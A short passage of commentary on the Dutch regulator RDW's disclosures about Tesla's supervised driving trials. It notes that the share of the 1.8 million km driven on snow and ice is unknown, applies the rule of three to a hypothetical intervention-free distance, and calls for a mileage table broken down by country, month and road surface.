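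RDW's public statements don't show how much of the 1.8 million km was driven on snow and ice. It could be 300,000 km or almost none. If it was 300,000 km and the supervising drivers never had to prevent a collision over that distance, the rule of three would support a rate below one such intervention per 100,000 km, which would be impressive for a first winter. A table of kilometres by country, month and road surface would resolve the uncertainty without revealing any of Tesla's code.
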